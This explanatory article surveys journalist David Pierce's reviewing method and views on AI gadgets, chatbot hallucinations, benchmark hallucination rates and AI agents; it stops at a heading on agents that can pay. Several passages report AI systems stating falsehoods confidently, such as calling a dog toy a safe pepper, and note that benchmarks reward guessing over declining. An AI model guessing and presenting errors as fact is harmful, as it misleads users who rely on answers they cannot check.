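# David Pierce on AI hype, AI agents and consumer risk

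## Who David Pierce is and how he judges AI

David Pierce is a technology journalist and editor-at-large of The Verge, a news site that covers consumer technology. He co-hosts its podcast, The Vergecast, and writes Installer, a weekly newsletter of recommendations. Much of what he now tests and talks about is artificial intelligence, which he approaches as a product reviewer. He judges a product by what it does for an ordinary user today and gives little credit for what it might do later.

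Pierce was among The Verge's first hires when it launched in 2011. According to *Protocol's Pierce hired by The Verge to co-host podcast* (Roush, 2022), he served as deputy editor and left in 2015. He was then a senior writer at Wired, a columnist at The Wall Street Journal and editorial director of Protocol, another technology news site. He returned to The Verge in April 2022, mainly for the podcast, and now describes himself as "a podcaster who sometimes writes for The Verge".

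In June 2022 the podcast went to two episodes a week, with Pierce hosting the new midweek one, Talking Biz News reported. That episode later moved to Tuesdays, while Pierce and Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, shared the Friday show. In June 2026 Pierce announced in *Casey Neistat's guide to posting every day* that the show would move to every weekday. He and Patel still discuss the week's news on Fridays, and Pierce leads the other four days with a changing group of colleagues and guests. He also hosts Version History, a researched show about notable technology products of the past.

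Pierce is an enthusiast by temperament. In July 2026, Casey Newton, the journalist who runs the newsletter Platformer, interviewed him for *The man who tried 200 to-do apps has some advice about AI*. The 200 is Pierce's own conservative estimate, and he had switched notes apps on the day of the recording. In late 2025, he was trying out AI helpers and had the spare button on his iPhone set to open the voice mode of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. So when Pierce pans an AI product, he had usually hoped it would work.

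### The terms

Most of the AI products Pierce covers run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that use a large language model to answer typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The model produces text that is likely given what came before, and likely text can be wrong. A false statement that an AI system presents as fact is called a hallucination. An invented restaurant closing time looks just like a real one, so the user has to check another source to spot it.

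An AI assistant is a product that helps one person with everyday requests, by voice or text. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using apps, files or websites on the user's behalf. A single product can be both, because "assistant" describes what it is for and "agent" describes how it works. When Google announced an agent called Gemini Spark in May 2026, *Google I/O 2026* (Toback, 2026) distinguished chatbots, which answer questions, from the newer products, which complete multi-step tasks.

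Google has since renamed Spark "Tasks". According to Google's product page, Tasks can work inside Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and Maps, and users can link more than 50 outside apps, including OpenTable for restaurant bookings and Instacart for groceries. Google leaves these connections off until the user turns them on. With this access, an agent's mistake can go beyond a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user may or may not believe. The agent could send someone a mistaken email or book a restaurant table for the wrong night.

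Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. It is mostly a goal or a forecast, which makes it an awkward subject for Pierce, who reviews products by using them.

### How he reviews a product

Pierce explained how he tests products in October 2025 in *David Pierce*, an episode of Cortex, a podcast about how creative people work. He first tries each thing the product can supposedly do ten times, which often takes about a day. Then he tries to stop testing and simply live with the product, which he considers harder because reviewers "don't use the products like people do". He gives the example of a battery test, in which a reviewer who runs benchmarks on a phone for 11 hours straight will get a number that no normal owner would ever see. When he lives with an AI gadget, he has to notice himself reaching for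 his phone, put it away and ask the gadget instead.

Pierce can usually reach a view in a week, although when asked how long a review needs, he first answered "always more than you have". He doesn't like to start writing until he can tell the whole story aloud, and he goes back to testing whenever he comes to something in a draft that he hasn't tried. He also filmed much of his testing of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable AI device he disliked, as it happened, so that viewers could watch the attempts and disagree with his conclusion if they wanted.

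Pierce next compares the product with its maker's promise. He likens a review to sports reporting, where the story has an ending because the team either wins or loses. A company may talk for years about changing the world, but once the product arrives, somebody can check. *Gemini Spark is the most impressive and terrifying AI experience I've had yet* (2026) follows the same structure. It opens with a promise from four years of product demonstrations, that AI will plan your trip. Pierce then writes that, in his experience until then, AI could suggest the six most obvious things to do in any city and not much else. He goes on to report that Spark was very different, which shows that his method can produce good surprises as well as bad ones.

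The last step in Pierce's reviews is the verdict, which The Verge gives as a score out of ten. He finds scores both "useful and horrible". They are useful because they force a decision, and he calls criticism that describes a product and leaves the reader to decide "cowardly". His objection is that nobody agrees on what the numbers mean. A five means fine on The Verge's scale, but readers take it for a disaster. His scores are therefore easy to misread as evidence about AI products without the text that goes with them.

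He has rules about fairness too. One is the "no surprises" rule The Wall Street Journal gave its reporters, which requires them to call a person before publishing anything unpleasant about them and tell them everything unpleasant the story will say. Pierce doesn't apply this automatically to product reviews, since a company could use the warning to publish its own version first, but he tries not to write anything he wouldn't say to the founders. He also leaves obscure bad products alone, because he thinks a thousand words on a gadget nobody was going to buy helps no one. And he rejects the idea that reviewers kill products. He argued on Cortex that if he had savaged the AI Pin while everyone else loved it, he would have looked like an idiot and the Pin would have been fine.

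This is a good way to find out whether a product keeps its promises and whether it is annoying to own. It is less good at finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 500, ten tries have about a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, but a service with millions of users would produce such answers all day. Loss of privacy is also hard to catch, because anything amiss may not look wrong during the week of testing. The verdict also applies to only one version of a product, so for AI software it may be out of date within months.

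### What kind of record this is

Pierce's views on AI appear in formats with different purposes, so they shouldn't all be read the same way. Installer is positive by design. He said on Cortex of the things he considers for it, "If I don't like them, I'm not going to tell you about them." When readers write in angry about the privacy policy of something he recommended, he concludes that he should have left the product out, and he doesn't think he has to list drawbacks in the newsletter. So readers can infer almost nothing from an AI app's absence from Installer, since he may have hated it or never opened it. His reviews lean the other way, at least at the bottom of the scale, because he only pans products that people are already talking about.

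For a long time, the plan for The Vergecast's Friday show was a list of links that Pierce and Patel were each supposed to read beforehand, and by Pierce's account they built the episode a few hours before recording. By autumn 2025 a new producer had made the preparation about five times longer, but the conversation remains unscripted, so remarks on the show are often first reactions. Remarks by Patel, The Verge's AI reporter Hayden Field and others represent their own views, not necessarily Pierce's.

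Most of this material concerns consumer harm, which is damage to the people who buy, use or are exposed to a product, such as wasted money, bad advice or lost privacy. Larger AI risks are harms to a whole society or beyond, such as mass unemployment, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Pierce discusses some of these, but his reviews, recommendations and conversations don't amount to a worked-out theory of them, and his general statements need reading with that in mind.

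### The "software" rule

Pierce came closest to stating a general principle near the end of the Platformer interview, when Newton asked what he would tell people who are anxious about AI and their jobs. Pierce answered that staying ahead is "wildly overrated", and that the message everyone is selling, get on the AI train or get left behind, is "pernicious and frankly wrong". He then shared a trick he often recommends, which is to replace the word "AI" with "software" when reading about it, so that "everything gets a little more understandable and a lot less scary". He added, "Sometimes it's very good software. But you should treat it like software."

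Replacing "AI" with "software" works mainly by removing a persuasive word. "AI will run your household" sounds like the start of an era, while "Software will run your household" sounds like a sales pitch, so a reader knows to ask whether it works, what it costs and what happens to their data if the company folds. The substitution also guards against treating a program as a person. Pierce told Newton to think of AI as he would a laptop, as a tool and not a replacement for a brain or a family. When Newton laughed at the mention of family, Pierce said Newton would be surprised.

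Pierce also supports the rule with a historical argument, comparing AI to the spreadsheet, which people expected to put accountants out of work. Accountants kept their jobs, calculated faster and forecast further ahead, and skill with Excel became part of the work. The spreadsheet is a reasonable guide to what happens next if AI is software, but a much weaker one if AI differs from earlier software in some way that matters, so the analogy can't prove the rule.

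The objection is that some AI does differ from other software. A spreadsheet calculates what its user typed in and does nothing further. An agent gets a goal and chooses the steps itself, including steps its user never thought of. Its developers didn't write those steps in advance either, because the underlying model learned its behavior in training. Users still need to ask about price and reliability, but with an agent they also need to ask what it will do in situations its instructions don't cover, whose interests it serves when it deals with a shop's agent, and whether they can stop it halfway. In another interview in the same series, with Amjad Massad of the coding company Replit, Newton found plausible a future in which agents use apps for people and pay other agents from their own wallets "while we're not looking". "It's just software" would still be true in that future, but it would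 leave out most of what is new.

Pierce's own reaction to Spark, Google's AI agent, supports the same conclusion. Not long before he offered Newton a word swap to make AI less scary, he called Spark "terrifying" in a headline, with the line "the future sure is creepy" underneath. His reaction came from using the agent for a few days rather than from a theory of AI risk.

A defender of the rule could answer that "software" doesn't mean "harmless", since viruses and the systems that run banks are software too. Engineers who treat a program as software limit what it can touch, keep logs and assume it will fail, which is roughly how one would want people to treat an agent. Pierce himself tells people not to let agents manage their finances, so this seems a fair defense of the rule as he practices it. It works less well for the rule as he stated it, because he offered it as a way to feel calmer,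 and most people who hear "software" think of something that does what it's told. The substitution works well for judging a sales pitch, but before giving an agent access to an email account, a reader would do better to ask the questions about control that it leaves out.

### "None of it has changed yet"

Speaking about ordinary people's productivity in the same interview, Pierce said that people had convinced themselves their whole way of doing things was about to be overturned. "But actually," he added, "none of it has changed yet." Asked what AI had changed about how normal people work over the past year, he said it had changed less than he would have expected. He had seen people hand over tedious chores, like converting a folder of image files, but had found no enthusiasm for letting AI run their lives.

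Taken literally, "none" is too strong, since by Pierce's own account Claude had cleared the marketing emails out of his inbox in 45 seconds. It was also wrong by then about at least one profession. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison had described a turning point for AI coding tools the previous November, and in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026) he called software engineers "bellwethers for other information workers". If that is right, Pierce was describing a lag, and the people he talks to would see similar changes later than programmers did. He might answer that programming is unusual because code can be run to see whether it works, which isn't possible with a list of priorities.

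The remark also reflects when Pierce made it. By November 20, Google had made the agent that unnerved him in the spring free to use. That day, The Verge (2026) listed an episode in which Patel and Pierce discussed testing agents on email.

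## AI gadgets, chatbot errors and broken promises

Pierce's main complaint about the AI industry is that companies charge people now for what a product may become later, and may never finish it. He developed this complaint in the spring of 2024, when two startups, Humane and Rabbit, began selling small devices that replaced a phone's apps with an AI assistant. He reviewed both devices for The Verge within a month. He had hopes for both, and was optimistic that AI would eventually handle a lot of fiddly chores.

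### The Rabbit R1

The R1 is a bright orange plastic square, about three inches across, with a camera, a small screen, a scroll wheel and a button to press while talking. Rabbit introduced the $199 device in January 2024 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. Pierce wrote in *Rabbit R1 review* (May 2, 2024) that more than 100,000 people had preordered it based on promises and demonstrations. Those orders would total about $20 million if all of them were completed.

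The R1 stood out because Rabbit promised a "large action model". While a large language model produces text, this one would learn how an app works and then operate it for the owner. An owner would be able to edit a photo in Photoshop by saying which person to remove, or ask for a spreadsheet of a company's last six quarters of earnings. Pierce found "basically no evidence" of such a model in the device he tested. The R1 connected to four apps: Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. To link them, he had to log in to each company's website through a browser that Rabbit controlled, which struck him as "icky and insecure".

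He never got into Midjourney because its bot checks kept rejecting him. He also never managed to order a meal or a ride. DoorDash requests brought up a warning that the service might load slowly, then an error a second later. With Uber, he sometimes got as far as reading out both addresses before the request failed.

Spotify did connect, and the R1 usually played the song or artist Pierce named, though sometimes in a lullaby version. About a third of the time, it confirmed a request and then played nothing. When Pierce asked for Discover Weekly, his personal Spotify playlist, he got a song called "Can You Discover?" When he asked for the podcast Armchair Expert, he got a song from *Moana*. Pierce pointed out that simple automation without any AI would have done better, since typing either name into Spotify's search box brings up the right result first.

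Pierce showed the R1 a bag of Cool Ranch Doritos, and it correctly answered a question about the calories. Seconds later, he held up one of the chips, and the R1 confidently identified it as a taco. He moved the chip and tried again, but got the same answer.

He did like some features. The camera did well with the monuments on the National Mall in Washington, and the voice recorder was good enough that he kept using it for to-do lists and diary entries, though $199 is a lot to pay for a voice recorder.

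Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, responded to the criticism by saying that the R1 was only at the start of its journey and that such products improve only if people use them. To Pierce, that argument made the launch look like a deliberate trick, with thousands of customers paying to "beta-test a product", which he wrote "feels cruel". People in a beta test, a trial of unfinished software, normally know the product is unfinished and don't pay to take part. Pierce had no proof of what Lyu intended, and his wording allows for that, but he could show that the R1 fell short of what the keynote had promised.

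Not every R1 failed in all the ways Pierce's did. The reviewer in Gizmodo's *an attempt at reviewing the rabbit r1* (2024) got DoorDash to work, and Midjourney too after a day of troubleshooting with Rabbit's staff. Yet the reviewer still preferred to order food on a phone, where it is easier to browse. Software updates can fix errors but can't enlarge the screen, so this is arguably the worse problem for Rabbit. M.G. Siegler was more forgiving in *A Rabbit Hunt*, a response to an earlier article in which Pierce had tried the R1 for a morning. Siegler thought Rabbit had set the price and expectations correctly for something half-baked. That defense works for buyers who wanted a $199 curiosity, but less well for those who believed the keynote, in which Rabbit presented the R1 as able to do nearly everything a phone does, only faster.

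### The Humane AI Pin

Humane's AI Pin was a screenless computer that attached to the wearer's clothes with a magnet, answered spoken requests and projected green text onto the wearer's palm. It cost $699 plus $24 a month, or $987 for the first year. After nearly two weeks with it, Pierce wrote in *Humane AI Pin review* (April 2024) that he couldn't think of anyone who should buy one. For every request that succeeded, three or four failed. The Pin overheated and couldn't set a timer or read a calendar, and he could rely on it only to tell the time.

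When Pierce raised these problems, Humane's co-founder Bethany Bongiorno told him that a large update that summer would add timers, calendar access and more. He answered with The Verge's rule: "we review what's in the box, never the promise of future updates." This rule underlies most of what he has written about AI products since. He applied it to the AI Pin even though he said in the same review that the device would probably get better. He also wanted what Humane was selling even more than he had expected, because so many of the things he did on his phone took a single step but ended with him lost in TikTok. He hoped Humane would keep going, make the Pin faster and cheaper, and perhaps build a watch or glasses instead.

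By mid-2024 Humane had reportedly shipped only a few thousand AI Pins, and returns were outpacing sales. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy much of its technology and hire many of its staff for $116 million. At the end of that month Humane shut down the servers that the Pin needed for calls, messages and AI answers. People who had paid $699 for a Pin in the hope of future updates were left with a device that could barely do anything.

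### The cost of waiting for assistants

In March 2025 Pierce extended the complaint from two startups to the whole industry in a column for The Verge, *All this bad AI is wrecking a whole generation of gadgets*. Analysts had predicted that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, would start a "supercycle" of phone upgrades, and Amazon and Google had described homes full of devices that anyone could control by voice. All of this depended on assistants becoming good enough to replace typing and tapping, which they had not. "The tech still doesn't work," Pierce wrote. The Week's *Not there yet*, a digest of commentary on Apple's troubles, quoted him as finding it "hard not to feel bait-and-switched".

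Pierce's larger point was that the focus on AI had held back ordinary gadgets. He argued that some companies had more or less stopped releasing new devices until the AI was ready, while others released dull updates whose only new idea was to add AI. Buyers therefore got neither the promised assistant nor a better ordinary gadget.

Pierce's best example was Apple, which had used the promise of a much more capable Siri to sell the iPhone 16. That month it confirmed that the new Siri would arrive only "in the coming year" and took down an advertisement showing the features, Axios reported in *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). The features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time, according to details of an internal meeting that Mark Gurman of Bloomberg obtained and Simon Willison highlighted in his post *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing,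 Promises Fixes* (2025). As Pierce's rule implies it should, Apple held back a product that wasn't ready, but only after people had bought phones to get it. One was the Guardian columnist John Naughton, who wrote, in a passage The Week also included, that he "fell for it and upgraded".

The column is convincing about AI assistants, but its claim that AI made other gadgets worse is harder to establish. It is a plausible guess about what companies might have built without the assistants. Phones had been changing less from year to year well before ChatGPT, so they would probably have become somewhat duller anyway. Pierce had also praised Meta's smart glasses in his R1 review as a good way to extend what a phone can do, and Meta was working on AI too.

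### Why confident errors matter in an assistant

The taco mistake is funny because nothing depended on it, and wild answers may even be part of the fun in a toy. But the R1 also identified a red dog toy as a stress ball, then a tomato, then a red bell pepper, and told Pierce that the pepper was safe to eat.

People use an assistant to avoid doing or looking up something themselves. They save very little if they have to check every answer, so they need some sign of which answers are unreliable. Hallucinations come with no such sign. While testing the AI Pin, Pierce asked it whether dogs can safely eat grapes. They can't, because grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs, but someone who has to ask wouldn't recognize a wrong answer. The owner would consult a vet or a search engine after hearing "I don't know", but not after a confident "yes".

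Access to current information does not always prevent errors. The R1 used Perplexity, an AI search engine, for news and sports. On the evening of April 29, Pierce asked it whether the Celtics were playing. It answered that their next game wasn't until April 29, though the game was already well under way.

Pierce thought part of the problem was that nobody can see how these products work. A phone has buttons that show what is possible and respond at once to a tap. With the AI Pin, he wrote, "you just close your eyes and hope for the best." When a request fails, the user can't tell whether it was badly worded, beyond the device's abilities or unlucky.

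Two weeks after the R1 review, as Google prepared to place AI-written summaries above its search results, Pierce asked Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, about accuracy. In *Google is redesigning its search engine* (May 2024), Reid told him that any language model has "a balance between creativity and factuality" and that Google would "skew it toward the factuality side". Partly for this reason, Google had built a version of its Gemini model for search. Reid also said that Google would still use its established data for something like a sports score, and would use Gemini to understand the question, however oddly someone phrased it. Pierce added in parentheses that Google would surely face plenty of false summaries anyway.

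Reid treated the amount of invention as something a company can adjust. Alex Cranz, then an editor at The Verge, used the remark that same month in *We have to stop ignoring AI's hallucination problem*, a column that goes further than Pierce did. Cranz pointed to an advertisement in Google's keynote in which the AI suggested fixing a jammed film camera by opening the back, which would ruin the photos. Cranz also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said in 2023 that developers could make models answer only when completely sure, but that such models "won't have the magic that people like so much". Cranz thought the magic wasn't worth the errors, because people use computers to get accuracy that they lack themselves.

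### "It will get better"

The obvious reply to Pierce is that AI products improve after launch, often quickly, which a harsh early review can't show. The programmer Manton Reece, in *AI Pin reviews are in* (2024), called Pierce's review devastating but argued that this was a time to experiment, and that people shouldn't judge Humane or Rabbit too harshly on a first attempt. Maxwell Zeff pointed out in *These Tech Products Notoriously Got Wrecked by First Reviews* that much of the technology people use today got terrible first reviews. Ian Carlos Campbell, in *AI Gadgets Will Never Be 'Finished'*, described how these devices could go from wrong answers to right ones within hours, because most of the work happens on a company's servers. Pierce saw such improvements during his week with the R1, when Rabbit fixed the clock, extended the standby battery life and reduced the weather forecast's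 location error from thousands of miles to about 15.

Zeff's history is weaker evidence than it looks because it lists products that recovered from bad reviews and leaves out the ones that deserved them. Campbell saw that companies can also use constant updates to excuse a product that is frustrating now. But the core of the reply is right. AI did get much better within two years, as Pierce's own surprise at Google's Spark in 2026 suggests, though too late for the people who had bought the Pin.

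Alexa+ is a fairer test of the reply, because Amazon had money, a decade of experience with voice assistants and an existing audience. The company rebuilt Alexa around large language models, ran an early-access program for about a year and released the new version across the United States in February 2026. Amazon (2026) charges $19.99 a month for Alexa+ or includes it in a Prime membership, and tells customers it will keep getting smarter, faster and more capable.

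The first reactions were unenthusiastic. Gizmodo's *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* reported complaints on Reddit about slow and inaccurate answers. Its writer hadn't tested Alexa+ at length, but had used Google's equivalent, Gemini for Home, for a couple of months and found it slower than the assistant it replaced and no more reliable. Other reviews were more favorable. Notebookcheck's *Alexa+, the Liar?* (2026), a June test, called the upgrade "a massive leap forward" that in some cases overshot its goal. In July, BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026) argued for subscribing but noted complaints about errors, lag and chattiness.

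The most detailed of these tests came that summer from the veteran technology reviewer David Pogue, in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*. He gave Alexa+ 135 tasks, many from Amazon's own list of things to try, and it got about half right. It succeeded at some tasks that the gadgets of 2024 had failed at. He ordered an Uber to Grand Central Terminal by voice, and Alexa+ moved his calendar appointments without a mistake.

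The failures would have been familiar to Pierce too. Pogue asked for Dave Brubeck's "Take Five" and got other jazz, then an announcement that the right track was playing, then 23 seconds of silence. After hours of troubleshooting, he found that Alexa+ had listed his Spotify account as free, which doesn't allow requests for particular songs, and had never told him. It also directed him to buttons in its own app that don't exist. Pogue guessed that executives had shipped the product early and planned to fix it later, and he said this treated paying customers as "unwitting, unpaid beta testers". Pierce had made much the same criticism of a startup two years before.

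Amazon replied that Pogue's experience wasn't typical, that feedback was increasingly positive and that it had begun fixing several of the bugs. It may be right about most customers, since it can see how millions of people use Alexa+ and Pogue had one household with an unusual number of linked accounts, but that doesn't help an owner whose music won't play.

An update can also take away something that worked, which the argument from improvement leaves out. Martin Thalberg, who has used Alexa for years, switched Alexa+ off after a week, as he explained in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (November 2026). He wanted it for lights, timers, alarms, a shopping list and the radio, and he thought Amazon had made Alexa cleverer but spoiled those functions. People who bought an Echo speaker for its timers became part of an experiment they had never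 signed up for.

### How often models guess

Reviews like these don't show whether a failure came from the model or from its connection to Spotify. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, measures models' factual errors more directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) introduced the company's benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Most tests give zero points both for a wrong answer and for declining to answer, so guessing can only help a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that this encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Its main score therefore subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question incorrectly than correctly.

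The same test also produces a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In October 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent. The Google models ran at high effort and the others at maximum.

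The 59 percent rate is the share of the questions Astra didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, so it doesn't mean that Astra is wrong 59 percent of the time. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At a rate of 59 percent, it answers 236 of the other 400 wrongly and declines 164, so 28 percent of the 836 answers it gives are false. Suppose a second model gets only 400 right but answers just 4 percent of the rest wrongly. It gives 24 wrong answers and declines 576 times, so about 6 percent of its answers are false. The second model would be more annoying to use because it declines so often, but its answers would be much easier to trust.

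A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that declines most questions it can't answer, has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1 percent. Astra, meanwhile, got the second-highest share of questions right, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The questions are also hard and test what a model can recall, so these rates don't predict how often a chatbot with web search will get a restaurant's closing time wrong.

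The results support both sides of the dispute over improvement. Argon shows that a leading model can mostly refrain from guessing, which supports the people who told Pierce to wait. But knowledge and restraint don't necessarily improve together. Carbon, released four weeks after Argon, was the stronger model overall but had the higher hallucination rate, as Carl Franzen noted in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026). A model that knows more but still guesses may be harder for an ordinary user to handle, because people stop checking after a long run of correct answers.

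Pierce's rule about what is in the box also applies here. When Artificial Analysis published the two lowest of these October rates, Google was offering both models only to selected users.

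## What he would and would not hand to an AI agent

AI agents are supposed to operate other software for their owners, as Rabbit promised in 2024 that the R1 would. By July 2026 Pierce thought the gap between what companies said about AI and what users got was "genuinely smaller", as he told Casey Newton in the Platformer interview (full transcript in StationLM's *He tried 200 to-do apps so you don't have to*, 2026). But he answered "Everything agentic" when Newton asked which AI workflow probably takes more time to maintain than it saves.

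He can't have meant that literally, because in the same conversation he praised Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool that works through a folder of files, and described Claude clearing out part of his email. Both are agent work, but his examples of "agentic" were software that books something for him or buys his groceries. In practice, he hands over dull jobs when he can check the result or doesn't much care about it. He keeps control of his money and priorities, and he does the work that helps him understand a subject himself.

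### From Windows to Gemini Spark

The notes for *Get ready to meet your AI best friend*, an October 2024 episode of The Verge's Vergecast, called most agent technology "woefully unfinished". An August 2025 episode, *We found stuff AI is pretty good at*, collected uses that did work. Senior reviewer Victoria Song hosted it, and the examples came from various Verge staffers, so they aren't evidence of Pierce's own views. The staffers used AI to plan a cross-country move, make a child's bedtime easier and build an app for a tabletop game. They also used it to supplement web searches, with the advice to always double-check.

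In November 2025, Pierce and Patel discussed Microsoft's effort to put agents into nearly every part of Windows in The Verge's *AI agents are invading your PC* (2025). The episode's introduction, quoted in Briefly's *AI agents are invading your PC*, described Windows 8 as an earlier attempt to change everything at once and said people were mostly grateful when Windows went back to normal. Pierce raised the same doubt about demand in June 2026, just after Google had shown Spark and Microsoft had shown an agent project called Scout. Introducing an episode about both, *This is your laptop… on AI*, Pierce (2026) asked, "Does anyone actually want this?"

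Pierce's own test of Spark partly showed what he would hand to an agent. He began with errands, asking it to find email subscriptions worth canceling and unfinished tasks in his Google Docs, and it did both well. Then he asked it to plan a July weekend in Hershey, Pennsylvania, with his wife, two small children and a dog, deliberately not mentioning that they had concert tickets.

According to AIChief's *Gemini Spark*, a rewritten version of Pierce's review, Spark produced several thousand words of plans within minutes. They started with directions from his home address and included hotel pet fees, a nap time for the baby, his wife's dislike of onions, and the concert, with a note that the tickets covered parking. When Pierce added that his parents were coming to babysit, Spark suggested an Airbnb instead of a hotel. It then emailed the plan to his wife in a tone better suited to a colleague.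 Pierce expected to follow the itinerary almost exactly, though he found it unsettling to watch Google mine his family's records, even for his benefit.

Spark couldn't complete the booking because Airbnb wouldn't let it log in or pay, so it gave Pierce some available listings and left the rest to him. This largely explains how he could be amazed in the spring yet dismiss "everything agentic" in July. Spark had impressed him as a planner, and the agents he dismissed to Newton were mostly those that carry out transactions. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have solved the Airbnb problem, because the obstacle was Airbnb's security policy.

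Pierce's colleague had a similar experience. In *Gemini’s new AI agent is about as good as Google’s demo*, Peters (2026) found Spark "shockingly good" at some tasks but doubted that it was worth the money and the possible loss of privacy. Google was then rolling Spark out to subscribers of its $99-a-month AI Ultra plan.

Some of his complaints about buying things through an agent would apply even if the agent made no mistakes. He tried ordering from Starbucks through ChatGPT but ran out of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to meter usage, before he got his coffee. He compared the experience to a café with no menus, where the barista recites every drink and then every kind of milk. People who knew Starbucks pointed out that its own app has a reorder button. It's hard to see how a conversation could be more convenient than that button for a regular order.

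### The email experiment

Pierce used to be an "inbox zero" person, someone who keeps no unhandled email. By the summer of 2026 his inbox was in the worst state of his adult life, so he decided to see how much of it AI could clean up.

Claude started with the marketing mail. Pierce says the clothing retailer Lands' End emails him "every eight minutes", and Claude quickly identified such messages as ones he didn't need. The cleanup took 45 seconds, and Pierce thought it would have taken him anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. The job was also easy to define, because Claude needed to know very little about Pierce to recognize a sales email.

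Then Claude moved on to his primary inbox, where it "started getting almost everything wrong". Pierce said this was because Claude rated a message as probably very important if the sender wrote as though it was. But the sender wants Pierce's attention, and is a poor judge of whether he should give it.

This reminded him of search engine optimization, the practice of designing web pages to rank higher in search results. A search engine can't measure a page's quality directly, so it relies on signs of quality, and publishers learn to add those signs to pages that aren't good. Pierce expects people who send email to do the same by writing in a personal tone, using his name a lot and beginning the subject line with "Re:" to suggest an earlier exchange. He called it "a completely gameable system".

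The comparison is good, but less discouraging than he made it sound. Search engines responded to gaming by using signals that were harder to fake, such as links from other sites, and people found search useful for decades even as the gaming continued. An email agent could give less weight to how a message sounds and more to whether Pierce has ever replied to its sender.

Pierce's experience also comes from a single inbox. He gave no count of the errors and didn't say what he had told Claude about his work or the people he cares about, so better instructions might have helped a lot. His explanation of why Claude failed is a guess based on its results, though a plausible one. This kind of failure also takes a lot of work to detect, because to find the important messages Claude had ranked too low, he would have to read the whole inbox, which is the job he was trying to avoid.

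Spark succeeded with the family weekend, although planning that trip, like the failed inbox task, required some idea of what mattered to Pierce. The two tests used different products, so comparing them can't isolate a cause, but the difference in material fits his explanation. A ticket confirmation records a fact and isn't written to influence an agent, while much of a primary inbox consists of people asking for things. Pierce also knew his own family, so he could read the itinerary and spot a mistake at once.

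Broad access to personal data doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Wired reviewer Reece Rogers gave Spark such access so it could plan a birthday party, but it didn't pick out the person most important to Rogers, according to FeedBagel's *Google's Gemini Spark AI Agent Plans a Birthday Party*.

### What makes a job safe to hand over

Pierce told Newton that he has thought since the beginning that AI is useful for things that "don't have right answers" and are "pretty low stakes". His first favorite use was movie recommendations, because if the model invents a movie, he can't watch it and picks another. He had made the same point in December 2025 in The Vergecast's *A very human vision for going all-in on AI*. Finding a plumber is similar. He doesn't need the greatest one in Alexandria, Virginia, because he will get three quotes anyway.

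This rule doesn't cover some of his best examples. Converting a folder of PNG images to JPEGs, putting research notes in chronological order and correcting photos that a camera has dated to 1982 all have right answers. These jobs are suitable because mistakes are fairly easy to see. Pierce wrote the notes himself, and he checks the order at the end. So his reason for handing something over is either that a mistake would do little harm or that he would notice it.

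An assistant that picks plumbers by their reviews can be gamed, just like one that ranks email by urgency, because businesses can solicit or fake good reviews. The three quotes protect Pierce, but someone with a burst pipe who hires the first plumber on the list has no such protection. Even the marketing purge carries some risk, because few people would check a thousand discarded emails for a lost receipt.

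Work priorities are a poor fit for an AI agent because mistakes can have serious consequences and are hard to notice, since a neglected task never comes up. Pierce said that anyone who trusts AI with their priorities will find that it fails "over and over and over again". He also said "Just don't do that" about letting agents manage personal finances.

He does his own research for a different reason. Each episode of Version History requires hours of reading, and he has tried giving the early stages to AI. "But every time I've done that, I think the show is worse," he said in the Platformer interview. He believes his knowledge of a subject depends directly on how much of the work he has done. He'll let AI suggest the ten most-cited sources on Nest, the smart-thermostat company, but he doesn't know exactly where to stop, and he worries about sliding from there to an outline for a show he has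 never read.

The AI products he likes mostly sort and retrieve things a person has already chosen. He uses Google's NotebookLM to find connections across documents. For example, he asks it whether any expert appears in all the white papers he has read, so he knows whom to call. He recommended MyMind, which costs about $13 a month and automatically categorizes the articles, quotes and pictures he saves. In December he praised Sublime, a similar tool that uses each saved item to suggest others. Its founder, Sari Azout, told him that Sublime leaves users to decide what belongs in their libraries. Pierce agreed with much of this, and described AI companies trying to do the collecting, connecting and creating from a single prompt as a "bleak future".

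Pierce tells people to keep AI agents away from their finances, but he was less consistent with Poppy, a startup's app that reads a user's calendar, email, texts and location and then sends prompts. He liked that it told him when to leave to beat traffic and that it pulled the login code out of long security messages. His example was a code from American Express, so he had let the app read a code that helps protect an account. He turned Poppy off after it kept reminding him to do laundry he had already done.

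### Agents that can pay

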